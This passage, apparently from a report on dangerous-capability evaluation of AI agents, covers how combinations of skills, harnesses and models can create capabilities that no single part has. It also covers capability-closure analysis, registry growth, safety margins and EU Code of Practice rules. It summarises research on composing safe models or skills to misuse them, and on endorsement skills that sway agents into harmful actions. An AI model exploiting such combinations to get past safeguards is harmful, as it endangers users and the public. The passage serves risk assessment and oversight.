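Greedy search requires less testing than any of these. The evaluators test every skill alone and keep the best, then test every remaining skill alongside it and keep the best addition, and so on. To build a set of five from 34,198 skills, they would test 170,980 sets instead of all 3.9 × 10²⁰ possible sets of five.

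But greedy search can miss skills that help only in combination. Here is an invented example with ten bottleneck tasks and three skills, of which the user may install two.

| Skills installed | Tasks solved (of 10) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 3 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A and B | 9 |

The evaluators pick skill C in the first round because it is the only skill that helps by itself. In the second round, adding either A or B to C doesn't help, so they stop with an agent that solves 3 tasks. They never test A and B together, although the agent solves 9 tasks with that pair.

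Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain if two conditions hold. Adding skills must never lower the score, and returns must diminish, meaning that a skill never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In the example, B adds nothing to an empty set and 8 tasks to a set containing A, so the guarantee doesn't apply. There is no reason to expect diminishing returns from skills that supply different parts of one job.

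Evaluators can catch some of these cases by testing larger bundles. A bundle of ten skills contains 45 pairs, so a little over 1,000 well-chosen bundles might be enough to cover every pair among 300 skills. That would take around 31,000 runs instead of 1.35 million. When a bundle does surprisingly well, evaluators can remove one skill at a time to see which ones matter. If the bundle did well because it contains A and B, removing either would lower the score. The method fails if the other eight skills distract the agent so much that it can't use A and B.

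### Spera's capability hypergraph

Someone who knew exactly what each skill allowed and how those abilities combined could, without running an agent, work out which sets of skills are dangerous. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proposes a way to do this.

A directed hypergraph can represent how capabilities combine. Each node is a capability, and each arc leads from one or more input capabilities to the capabilities they make possible. An arc applies only when all its inputs are present. In an ordinary graph, each arrow has a single starting point, so showing that two capabilities are needed at once requires an extra node for the combination.

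The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that can be reached from it. The evaluator finds it by starting with the capabilities the system has, applying every arc whose inputs are all present, adding the outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears. The evaluator also names a forbidden set of capabilities that the system must not reach. A system counts as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

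Take four capabilities:

- r, reading private files
- t, having private text ready to send
- p, posting publicly
- x, publishing private files, which is forbidden

There are two arcs, {r} → {t} and {t, p} → {x}.

| Starting capabilities | After one round | After two rounds | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r} | {r, t} | {r, t} | Yes |
| {p} | {p} | {p} | Yes |
| {r, p} | {r, p, t} | {r, p, t, x} | No |

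A reviewer might correctly approve a research assistant skill that only reads files and a social media skill that only posts. But an agent with both installed can publish the user's private files.

Spera's central theorem is that safety does not compose, meaning that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe when combined. The proof is an example with three nodes and one arc. The effect can't occur in an ordinary graph, because anything reachable from two sets together is already reachable from one of them. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about this effect for decades and presents the paper as a precise statement of it for AI systems.

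So approving skills one at a time can't show that a set of them is safe. Checking every pair isn't enough either, because pairwise checks would miss an outcome that needs three capabilities from three different skills. The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases occur.

The same framework could make the search much shorter. A closure never shrinks when capabilities are added, so if the closure of an entire registry contained nothing forbidden, that one calculation would be enough to show that all 3.9 × 10²⁰ sets of five are safe. A large registry would almost certainly fail this test, since it will have skills for reading files and skills for posting. The evaluators would then need to find the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations, such as {r, p}, that become safe if any one member is removed. An installation is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set, so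 a complete list would let evaluators check any user's installation quickly.

### How hard the calculations are

A computer can find a closure in time proportional to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of arcs, and k here is the largest number of inputs to any arc. That would be fast even for a big registry. Spera also proves that deciding whether joint arcs add anything new is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Splitting the work among many processors would therefore probably not speed it up much.

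Two other results in the paper are wrong. One is that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody is likely to find a fast method. A fast method follows from the definition. It computes the closure of the set and then the closure with each member removed in turn, which takes six calculations for a set of five.

Finding all the minimal unsafe sets can still be hard, because there may be a huge number of them. If a forbidden outcome needs ten ingredients, and each has its own pair of capabilities, either of which can supply it, there are 1,024 minimal combinations. Finding the smallest unsafe combination that a user could assemble is also hard in general, because it includes minimum hitting set, a standard problem for which nobody knows a fast method.

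The other mistake is Spera's claim that the number of capabilities in the closure has diminishing returns, which would guarantee that greedy search gets at least 63% of the possible gain. The paper's three-node example contradicts this. Adding either input alone to an empty set gives one capability, but adding both gives three, because the forbidden capability also appears. An evaluator who relied on the 63% guarantee could miss the combinations that the framework is supposed to reveal.

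### How common joint dependencies are

To find out whether arcs with several inputs matter in practice, Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them (95% interval: 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step depended on several capabilities at once. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the sequences. TaskBench came with its own labels. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks, but the paper lists those results as pending. The finding makes it hard to defend a safety check that considers only one input at a time. However, it doesn't estimate danger, because the sequences were ordinary jobs and most joint dependencies are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary.

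A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. Each arc becomes a rule such as "if the system has t and p, then it has x". Evaluators can therefore use existing methods to update results after a change without recalculating everything. The follow-up attributes the 42.6% figure to a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities, which doesn't match the first paper's account of the data.

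### Whether anyone knows what a skill can do

The framework takes the list of capabilities and arcs as given. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such a list for a real registry. They scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and defined ten forbidden combinations. The scanner found a forbidden combination within each of 869 skills. The other 651 passed individually, but the scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs among them.

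Most of these were false alarms. A person reviewed 200 matches between a flagged pair and a forbidden combination, and judged about 18% to be real risks after weighting for how common each combination was (95% interval 11% to 27%). Reading files together with sending data was the most common combination among flagged pairs, but only 2 of the 20 such matches reviewed were real. On these figures, at most about 7% of all pairs carry a real risk, which is up to 14,000 pairs in part of one registry. A check of single skills would have approved every skill in those pairs. The estimate depends on one reviewer, who had seen the verdicts of two AI models before deciding.

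The scanner's labels were also poor. It searched text and code for patterns, so a remark such as "no API keys needed" could trigger a label. On a sample of 50 skills, its labels agreed with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly better than chance. A better scanner would help, but some capabilities have no clear boundary. A program can look for code that sends data, but it has no comparable way to tell whether a laboratory guide gives a novice "the ability to culture a virus", because that depends on the reader and is a matter of degree.

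### When adding a skill takes something away

In Spera's framework, a system never loses a capability by gaining another. The Datalog paper proves that the framework can express only questions where adding capabilities can make a safe system unsafe but never make an unsafe one safe. But real agents sometimes do worse with more skills, as the paired tests showed. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra text distracted models.

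Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, measured how skills interfere with each other. They wrote 16 pairs of skills, each pair for the same job (such as writing a bug report) but with different rules, and gave both skills directly to seven models. The models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when they had only that skill, and 61–62% when they also had the other. Direct contradictions explained little of the drop. In 45–78% of outputs, the model obeyed every rule found only in one skill and ignored every rule found only in the other, even though those rules were compatible. Adding an unrelated second skill made no difference.

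The order of the skills often decided which one took over. In outputs where one skill took over, it was the first one listed 74% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B and 3% of the time with Phi-4-mini. The same set of skills can therefore give different scores depending on their order, so evaluators need to report the order as part of the configuration.

These rules were mostly about format, and skills for different steps of a job may interfere with each other less. Even strong interference wouldn't make an agent safe, because a user could combine the skills into one file or leave out the one that caused the trouble. When Claude Opus 5.5 combined each pair into one file, all seven models followed 96–99% of the rules that could be satisfied together.

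For this reason, the assumption that capabilities are never lost is defensible for release decisions. These depend mainly on the most an agent can do with any selection of the available skills, and adding skills to choose from can't lower that maximum. The assumption is wrong about what an agent will do with every skill in a given set installed, since some agents get worse with more skills, but evaluators shouldn't reject the framework for that reason alone.

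### What a closure check can certify

A closure check can show that a system has no route to a forbidden capability if the lists of capabilities and arcs are complete and the starting set is correct. It works best for abilities that software can block. If the harness prevents every outgoing connection, the agent can't post publicly, whatever skills it has installed. The check is much weaker for know-how, because nobody can list in advance every way a few pieces of technical advice might help a capable model.

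The starting set must include the model's own abilities and the tools in the harness. Many agents come with a command line and internet access, so even before the user installs a skill, they can read private files and post them online. In that case, the two skills in the example add no new capability, although they might make the agent more likely to use the capabilities it already has.

In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request and changed only the skills. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 11 of 18 with a pair the scanner had flagged as dangerous, and in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The models had no tools and only wrote replies, so the experiment measured only their willingness. Still, it shows that a harmful response from an agent with two skills is not evidence that the skills caused it.

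If the closure contains something forbidden, a route to it exists in theory. Only an experiment can show whether a particular agent can follow that route, how often it succeeds, and how much the skills contribute.

### Experiments on combined models and skills

Before public skill registries existed, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied but lacked the ability to carry them out (*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, 2024). On 300 tasks that involved writing deliberately insecure code, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Claude alone succeeded on none of the tasks, and Llama alone on about 3%, even when it could split the work into the same stages the pair used.

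That was the largest gain they found. Mistral 7B already succeeded about 24% of the time alone and reached 50% with Claude. GPT-4 judged all the results, and these models are no longer advanced, but the reasoning also applies to skills. Each model supplied something the other lacked, and testing either one alone would have greatly underestimated what a person could do with both. Jones and colleagues advised developers to keep testing a model after its release, since any new model could complete a dangerous combination. A new skill could also complete one.

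Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with skills in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. In 150 simulated cases, one skill could find a target and another could act on it. Harm occurred in at most 1.4% of runs on average when the agent had only one of the skills, and in 33.6% when it had both and was given an ordinary request. This difference is partly built into the scoring rule, which counted a run as harmful only if the agent acted on a target it had first discovered.

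The differences between models are more informative. With both skills, the rate was 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 0.7% even when the researchers explicitly told it to use both skills. It seems more likely to have declined the task than to have been unable to do it, so a low rate here doesn't show that the model lacks the capability.

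The same paper reports a joint effect that a list of technical capabilities would probably not show. When a review skill had endorsed a harmful installation, five models went ahead with it 83.9% of the time on average, compared with 1.1% without the endorsement. The review skill changed the agent's judgment about using a technical ability it already had, without adding a new one.

Xie and colleagues replace Spera's yes-or-no arcs with probabilities. They define the risk of a path from one skill to another as

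r = a × q

where a is the chance that the agent takes the path and q is the chance that it then causes harm. If there are N possible paths with an average risk of r, the chance that at least one causes harm is roughly 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. With 44,850 pairs and a risk of one in 10,000 for each, it comes to about 99%. The researchers offer this only as an approximation, since real paths are not independent. It also describes accidents better than deliberate misuse, because an attacker would look for the one pair that works best.

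For each promising pair, evaluators can measure the interaction between the two skills, just as they would for skills and a harness. They run the same tasks with neither skill, with each alone and with both, and calculate

interaction = c({A, B}) − c({A}) − c({B}) + c(∅)

For skills A and B in the invented example above, that is 90% − 10% − 10% + 10% = 80 points.

As with single skills, the evaluators should then repeat the test on new tasks to rule out luck. If the agent succeeded in 10% of runs whatever skills it had, and the evaluators ran each of the 1,024 sets from the threat scenario 30 times, about two sets would succeed in at least 30% of their runs by chance. If a set does as well on new tasks, the evaluators have found a real combination and can include its score in their estimate of the maximum. If none does, a dangerous combination could still involve steps they didn't list, skills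 they didn't test, or more than five skills.

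## Repeating the assessment as registries grow

Even if evaluators test every promising combination of skills they can think of, their results cover only the skills that existed at the time, and authors publish new ones every day. A developer therefore has to decide when to repeat the assessment, and how far below the capability threshold the agent must score to stay below it until the next assessment.

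### How fast registries have grown

Public skills barely existed before Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Li and colleagues found only 153 dated before October 16, 2025, the first day with at least 100 additions, and they think even those 153 dates are probably wrong. The busiest day in their data was April 7, 2026, with 33,692 new skills.

Several groups have counted public skills. *Agent Skills* (2026) covers the skills.sh directory. For ClawHub, the February figure below comes from VoltAgent, which maintains a list of OpenClaw skills, and the later figures come from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) covers SkillsMP, an index of skill files on GitHub. For *GitSkills* (2026), Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues searched GitHub directly.

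| Date in 2026 | Place | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | skills.sh | 40,285 | Listings |
| February 28 | ClawHub | 13,729 | Listings |
| March 20 | ClawHub | 33,399 | Listings, partly reconstructed from creation dates |
| June 6 | SkillsMP | 1,640,440 | Listings, of which 1,434,046 could still be downloaded |
| June 22 | ClawHub | 65,175 | Listings |
| July 14 | ClawHub | 68,096 | Listings |
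| July | GitHub | 3,797,117 | Every SKILL.md file found in public repositories, copies included |

ClawHub more than doubled in three weeks, almost doubled again in the three months to June 22, and then grew by only 4.5% in the next three weeks. During those last three weeks, 4,522 listings appeared and 1,601 disappeared. *From Anatomy to Smells*, a paper from July 2026, describes a public copy of skills.sh with 133,149 skills, which shows that skills.sh also kept growing after February.

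Counts of all the skills on GitHub depend heavily on the method. Destefanis and colleagues found 1,877,981 distinct files after removing exact copies, which made up half of the total. They kept splitting their search by file size until they could retrieve every result. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), published in the same month, counted 138,133, also after removing exact copies. Its count came from about 40 GitHub queries, plus skills from known repositories and one registry. Evaluators measuring growth have to count the same way each time, because comparing totals like these could make skills appear to have multiplied almost fourteenfold.

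### Why size is a poor measure of capability

One good skill can raise the maximum score, but adding useless skills doesn't change it, even if there are ten thousand of them. Many additions are close to useless. Copies add nothing, and most of the public skills in Han and colleagues' first tests made no difference to the pass rate. Some skills only repeat what models already know. *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab*, a developer's commentary, describes a collection of more than 50 skills that is just a reformatted version of a popular website on software architecture. Another collection advertises over 1,000 skills, but its directory holds about a tenth as many.

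A registry's contents can also change while its size stays the same. About 41% of the ClawHub listings that Xiong and Zhang examined had more than one version. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), authors often revise skills to refine them or fill gaps, and either kind of edit could make an unhelpful skill helpful. A skill can also change without an edit when it installs the latest version of a software package, and *skills registry threat models* (2026) notes that one skill may draw on several package registries.

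Registry size still matters a little, because each new skill could be one that takes the agent over the threshold. Of the ClawHub listings visible in June, 34,144 were new since March 20. If one new skill in 100,000 would take the agent over the threshold, the chance that at least one of these would is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁴¹⁴⁴, or about 29%. If half of them were copies, the chance would be about 16%. Nobody knows the real rate for any dangerous domain, and it would differ between domains.

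### What should trigger a new assessment

A full assessment takes a lot of computing and labor. In the running example, the agent attempts 200 tasks three times in each of three configurations, which makes 1,800 runs, and the evaluators spent 80 hours writing skills. Developers therefore need rules for when to repeat the assessment.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
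| Elapsed time | Gradual gains from any source | Jumps between two dates | A full assessment each time, even if nothing has changed |
| Registry growth | Bursts of publishing | One important skill, or edits to old ones | Very little to monitor, but copies cause false alarms |
| New skill in a sensitive category | Skills whose descriptions reveal a dangerous use | Mislabeled or private skills, and harmless-looking ones that combine | Daily screening, and tests of whatever it flags |
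| Jump on a small fixed test set | Large gains on those tasks, whatever the cause | Small gains, and gains on other tasks | Perhaps 90 runs a month |
| Incident | Uses that no evaluator had thought of | Misuse that nobody detects | Little until it happens, but by then someone may have suffered harm |
| Change of model or harness | Changes the developer makes | Changes that users make | A full assessment for every major update |

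Elapsed time is the simplest trigger for repeating an assessment, and rules that require regular reports or updates depend on it. Its main advantage is that nobody has to notice a change first.

Registry growth is an imperfect trigger for repeating an assessment. If a developer had retested each time ClawHub doubled, the spring boom would have prompted a new assessment after about three months. At the pace of late June and early July, the next doubling would take almost a year, but authors could publish a dangerous skill at any time before then. A developer would also have to watch more than one registry. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) compared software-engineering skills on four marketplaces and found that only 6.3% overlapped. Registry data can also become unavailable. During Xiong and Zhang's study, ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline and the site stopped showing the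 text of users' comments.

Screening for sensitive skills is the most direct approach, but it takes a lot of work. ClawHub gained about 375 listings a day between March and June, counting only those that survived until June. If a screen flagged 1% of these and evaluators ran each flagged skill 30 times, one registry would require about 110 runs a day. The screen would also miss some sensitive skills. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 listings and compared their verdicts with those of three automated scanners already in use on ClawHub. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look. A screen for dangerous capabilities would need different rules, so it might do better or worse.

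A method that doesn't require running each new skill could at least help to decide which skills to test first. In *SkillCT*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate nine aspects of a new skill's quality, such as whether different models follow it in the same way, by comparing it with similar skills among 4,098 that they have already assessed. But their scores measure how well a skill is made, so a harmless skill, such as one for planning weddings, can score highly. The method would be useful only after another screen had picked out the relevant skills.

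A small fixed test set measures the agent itself. The evaluators might choose 30 tasks and run each three times a month, loading the most relevant new skills. They should include the bottleneck tasks, because those matter most. But 30 tasks can reveal only a large jump, not gradual progress. If the agent gained 1.5 points a month, it would solve about half a task more each time, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Even a 6-point gain, the whole distance to the threshold in the running example, would be less than two extra tasks.

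Developers know when they change their own model or harness and can arrange tests around the change, sometimes under a plan that a regulator has approved in advance. They have less control over what other companies release. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini did much better on questions about what other people know and believe when it used harnesses built by stronger models. It also improved with a harness it built itself. A powerful new model from one company can therefore make another company's older agent more capable, so developers should treat its release as a reason to retest.

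No single trigger for repeating the assessment is adequate. A reasonable plan would combine a full assessment at fixed intervals, a small monthly test and daily screening of new skills in the dangerous domain, with an early full assessment after an incident, a large jump or a major change.

### Watching for new methods

Better methods for improving agents can spread as quickly as better skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers monitor leaderboards for agent benchmarks, such as SWE-Bench for software and Cybench for hacking, along with GitHub, new research papers, Reddit and X. When someone finds a new method, the developer would reassess models already in use. They also suggest working with outside groups that monitor how people use the models or share information about attackers.

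A few people could do this, and it relies on inventors of useful methods usually wanting credit for them. It won't reveal methods that criminals or governments keep secret. Attackers also read the same leaderboards and can try a new method on the day it appears, before the developer has tested it.

High leaderboard scores can also mislead. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied programs that repeatedly rewrite a harness and keep the changes that raise its score on a set of tasks. In 14 of the 21 settings with significant gains, more than half the gain came from overfitting to those tasks or from using more computing power per task. With the smallest models, the rewritten harness became a set of fixed rules that never called the model.

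Evaluators should discount any part of a new method's improvement that comes from overfitting, but not the part that comes from more computing power, because an attacker can also buy more. They can separate the two by running the method on their own unpublished tasks, once with the original computing budget and once with a larger one.

### The margin and the interval

The safety margin is the distance between the measured score and the threshold. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) recommend a "safety buffer" of this kind to allow for later improvements. They note that a developer can also create one by making the test easier to pass. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

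The margin has to last until the developer has finished the next assessment and acted on it. If M is the margin in points, g the agent's gain in points per month, T the number of months between assessments, and D the months needed to complete an assessment and respond, then

M ≥ g × (T + D)

With best-case skills, the agent in the running example scored 54% against a threshold of 60%, so the margin M is 6 points. If new skills and methods add 1.5 points a month, the margin will be gone in four months. If the developer repeats the assessment after three months, 1.5 points will remain. If it then takes a month to run the tests and respond, the agent will reach the threshold just as the developer finishes.

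The result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Assumed gain per month | Margin lasts | Left after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12 months | 4.5 points |
| 1 point | 6 months | 3 points |
| 1.5 points | 4 months | 1.5 points |
| 3 points | 2 months | None (3 points over the threshold) |

Repeating the tests doesn't restore the margin. If the estimate of 1.5 points is right, the agent will score 58.5% on the second assessment, and the developer will have a month left. Eventually the developer has to add safeguards, restrict which skills the agent can install, or withdraw the agent. A developer that has published the model's weights can't reliably do any of these, because people can keep running downloaded copies. For such a model, the margin would have to cover every improvement that anyone makes for as long as people use it.

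The 6 points also have to cover measurement error, because the 54% score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the developer reserves only one standard error for this, 2.5 points remain, and growth of 1.5 points a month would use them up in less than two months.

### Where a growth rate could come from

The rate of 1.5 points a month is invented, but evaluators could try to measure the real one. They could keep the model, harness and budget fixed and test the agent with skills from several dated snapshots, such as monthly ones from August to November. If they have no old snapshots, they could use creation dates to estimate what a registry contained at each date. However, the live registry includes only skills that have survived, in their latest versions. Of the 33,399 listings in Xiong and Zhang's March count, about 2,400 were gone by June.

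Even a careful measurement of past growth may predict the next three months poorly, because much of the progress comes in jumps. Li and colleagues' flood-risk skill caused a jump on a single task, and changes to a harness can cause one across a whole benchmark. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that automatic edits to the harness raised GLM-5's score on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, from 44.4% to 85.0%, with the same model, tools and budget.

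A jump may also come from something that previously had no effect. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested a small model with two additions to its harness, a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier attempts. The ledger alone did not improve the model's score, but the two together raised it by 8 to 9 points. Evaluators tracking the score over time would have seen no progress when the ledger was added, then a sudden rise when the lessons followed.

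Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody publishes a skill or method worth at least 6 points. The chance of at least one is then about 14% over three months and about 46% over a year. Testing monthly instead of every three months cuts the average time the agent stays above the threshold before the developer finds out from six weeks to about two, but it doesn't make a jump less likely. To protect against the jump itself, the developer needs a margin as large as the jump, or safeguards that work even if the agent crosses the threshold.

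### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to put a size on improvements like these. Their subject was post-training enhancements, which include tools, prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning. A 5-point gain on one benchmark may mean much more than a 5-point gain on another, so they looked for a common unit and chose the computing power used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and would have needed compute C′ to reach it without the enhancement, then

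compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved results on those tests at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5-fold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

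The researchers ran no experiments, and they describe the individual estimates as unreliable. People who publish an enhancement tend to choose tests on which it does well. The ratio also becomes very large when extra training hardly helps. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, their formula gave a gain of 1,200,000, and they thought some figures of this kind implausibly high. They couldn't calculate a gain for many agent harnesses, because a model can't do the tasks without a harness.

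Skills would often cause the same difficulty. If a skill contains a fact that was never in the training data, no amount of extra training on that data would supply it, so the ratio has no meaning. Even with a good estimate, a developer would need to know how many points a fivefold increase in compute would add on its own dangerous tasks.

A developer who assumes that the best available gain grows at a rate such as 1.5 points a month has little published evidence to support it. Davidson and colleagues wanted researchers to track this growth, partly to help developers set safety buffers. Eli and Joel tried to do so for SaferAI, which works on quantitative risk assessment. They arrived at very rough rates but concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that new experiments were needed, preferably on tasks close to the dangerous capabilities. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 took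 that more direct approach and reported its results in points. In 2026, Goemans and colleagues were still asking for better measurements. They think forecasts are more promising for gains from extra computing power at the time of use, where regular patterns have begun to appear, than for gains from tools and harnesses.

### When a repeat test gives a lower score

An agent may also do worse as its surroundings change. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) arranges 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks into 17 streams. In each stream, the agent starts with the most commonly needed tools, skills or specialist agents and receives less commonly needed ones in three to six stages, without losing any. At each stage, the benchmark retests the same model on the earlier tasks to see whether the additions have made the agent worse at them.

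Agents often performed worse as registries grew. The largest average relative loss was 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents, to which a lead agent delegates parts of a job. In the benchmark with the 34.7% loss, the lead agent initially solved about 5% of 63 tasks, so the loss amounts to roughly one task. On the other benchmark, lead agents failed at tasks they had previously solved mainly because they stopped calling specialists that had helped before, rather than because they wasted effort on new ones.

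Agents sometimes did better with more tools to choose from. On the benchmark of office work, an agent solved 30.2% of tasks with every tool in the catalog and 26.0% with only the tools the task was supposed to require, though it used almost three times as many tokens with the full catalog. Adding irrelevant skills made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence about public registries because the benchmark had only 42 skills and agents based on GPT-5 hardly opened any of them.

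These losses affect the agent's score when it chooses its own skills, not its maximum score. If the agent in the running example scored 42% with its own choice in November and 39% in February, the drop would give the developer no reason to lengthen the interval. The developer would need to repeat the best-case test to learn anything about the margin.

Old skills can also stop working because the software they describe has changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examined 105 new releases from 57 software projects. For each release, the researchers took a set of skills that matched the previous one and checked line by line which instructions were now wrong. Every release had made some instructions wrong, with a median of 92 lines per release. The agent could still find and load the outdated skills without any warning.

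The researchers then gave six leading agents the skills and the official list of code changes, and asked them to update the skills. They scored each agent on F₁, which combines the share of outdated lines the agent changed with the share of its changes that were needed. The scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. The agents often overlooked some of the affected files, and those that edited more freely also changed lines that were still correct. This part of the study measured how well agents maintain skills, not how much outdated skills lower their scores on ordinary tasks.

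The claim that adding skills to a registry can't lower the maximum assumes that everything outside the registry stays the same. If a web service changes its interface, the best skill for using it may fail until someone corrects it. An evaluator who repeats a test with last year's snapshot and this year's software could then record a lower score and wrongly conclude that the agent had become safer. Since a user can correct the outdated lines or install the older software, evaluators should do the same before they run the test.

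## What regulators and developers' policies require

The developer in the running example chose its own margin and the date of its next assessment. If it offers the agent in the European Union or has published a safety policy, it is subject to rules that limit both choices. But the people who wrote these rules mostly had models in mind, and few deal directly with tools that strangers add later.

The EU's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping people to build weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security,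 which is the relevant one here. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

### How the EU Code treats tools

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter in full. The chapter applies to models, not to the systems that companies build from them, but the assessment it requires appears to include skills. Its second recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, widens the assessment to "other software into which the model may be integrated". The recital also covers the whole system's architecture and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as companies can reasonably foresee them.

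A harness is plainly software of this kind. A skill is a less obvious case, because the agent loads the skill and nobody integrates a model into it. However, under another recital, the clauses should be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk, and it would be odd to count the harness but ignore everything it loads.

The chapter also defines "model" more broadly than people usually do. A model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools", and in risk assessment the word normally covers all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. In the earlier notation, the Code's "model" covers a range of values of h and S as well as m.

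A sensible reading of the definition is that an agent with access to a public registry is one version and the same agent without that access is another. An appendix supports this reading by listing access to tools, including other AI models, among the sources of systemic risk that companies must consider. The definition can't mean that every possible set of skills is a separate version needing its own assessment, since 300 skills form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets.

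### What companies must test before release

Appendix 3.2 requires companies to minimize under-elicitation by using state-of-the-art techniques, such as adjusting the harness and the tools. At a minimum, their evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario. They must also match the way people are likely to use the model, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

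To work out how a model is likely to be used, a company has to consider the systems it is planning for the model. It also has to consider systems that already use similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. So a company that sells access to a model can't ignore ClawHub if people already use similar models in OpenClaw, even if the company has never built a skill installer.

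These two requirements call for different tests. Letting the agent choose skills from a snapshot matches ordinary use fairly well, and gave a score of 42% in the running example. People intent on misuse would pick or write skills by hand, so the best-case score of 54% is closer to what they could achieve. The Code's definition of elicitation also supports using the best-case score, because the aim is to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The no-skill score of 38% satisfies neither requirement if the agent comes with a skill installer.

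The Code doesn't specify how much time or money evaluators should assume a misuser has. The closest it comes is in its rules on protecting models from theft, which describe an outside threat equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. By that standard, 80 hours of skill writing is far too little, since ten people working full time for three months would work about 4,800 hours. On the more pessimistic projection for the running example, 1,280 hours would be enough to reach the 60% threshold. A company could reply that few people who misuse agents have such a team, but it would have to defend that assumption for each scenario.

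The chapter is more specific about the evaluators' own resources. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and calls for enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

### Leaving room for skills that don't exist yet

Even a perfect test on the day of release would miss skills that people publish afterwards. Measure 4.1 deals with this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and changes in the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". Since access to tools is one of the listed sources, there is a strong case for including the growth of registries in the margin.

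The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, so each company has to justify its own, perhaps with the calculation described earlier. The Code's reference to past accuracy somewhat constrains a company's estimate of future gains. If a company expected its previous agent to gain one point a month and the agent gained three, the company would have trouble justifying the same estimate for its next agent.

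Measure 4.2 allows a company to release a model only if the risk is acceptable. If the company can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon stop being acceptable, it has to act before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model. In the running example, new skills and methods would use up the 6-point margin in four months, and a developer that believed this forecast would find it hard to argue that four months isn't soon.

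The company must explain its reasoning in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report must describe the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions in which the company's justification would no longer hold. For an agent with an open toolset, the publication of a much better skill is an obvious condition to include.

A useful condition would be precise. For example, the developer might write that its justification fails if any public skill takes the agent above 57% on the held-out tasks. However, the developer has grounds to update the report when a condition in it comes true, so a developer that wants to avoid extra work has a reason to write something vague, such as "a major change in capabilities", which hardly anything would clearly meet. The AI Office would have to object to such wording when it first receives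 the report.

### A stranger's skill that appears after release

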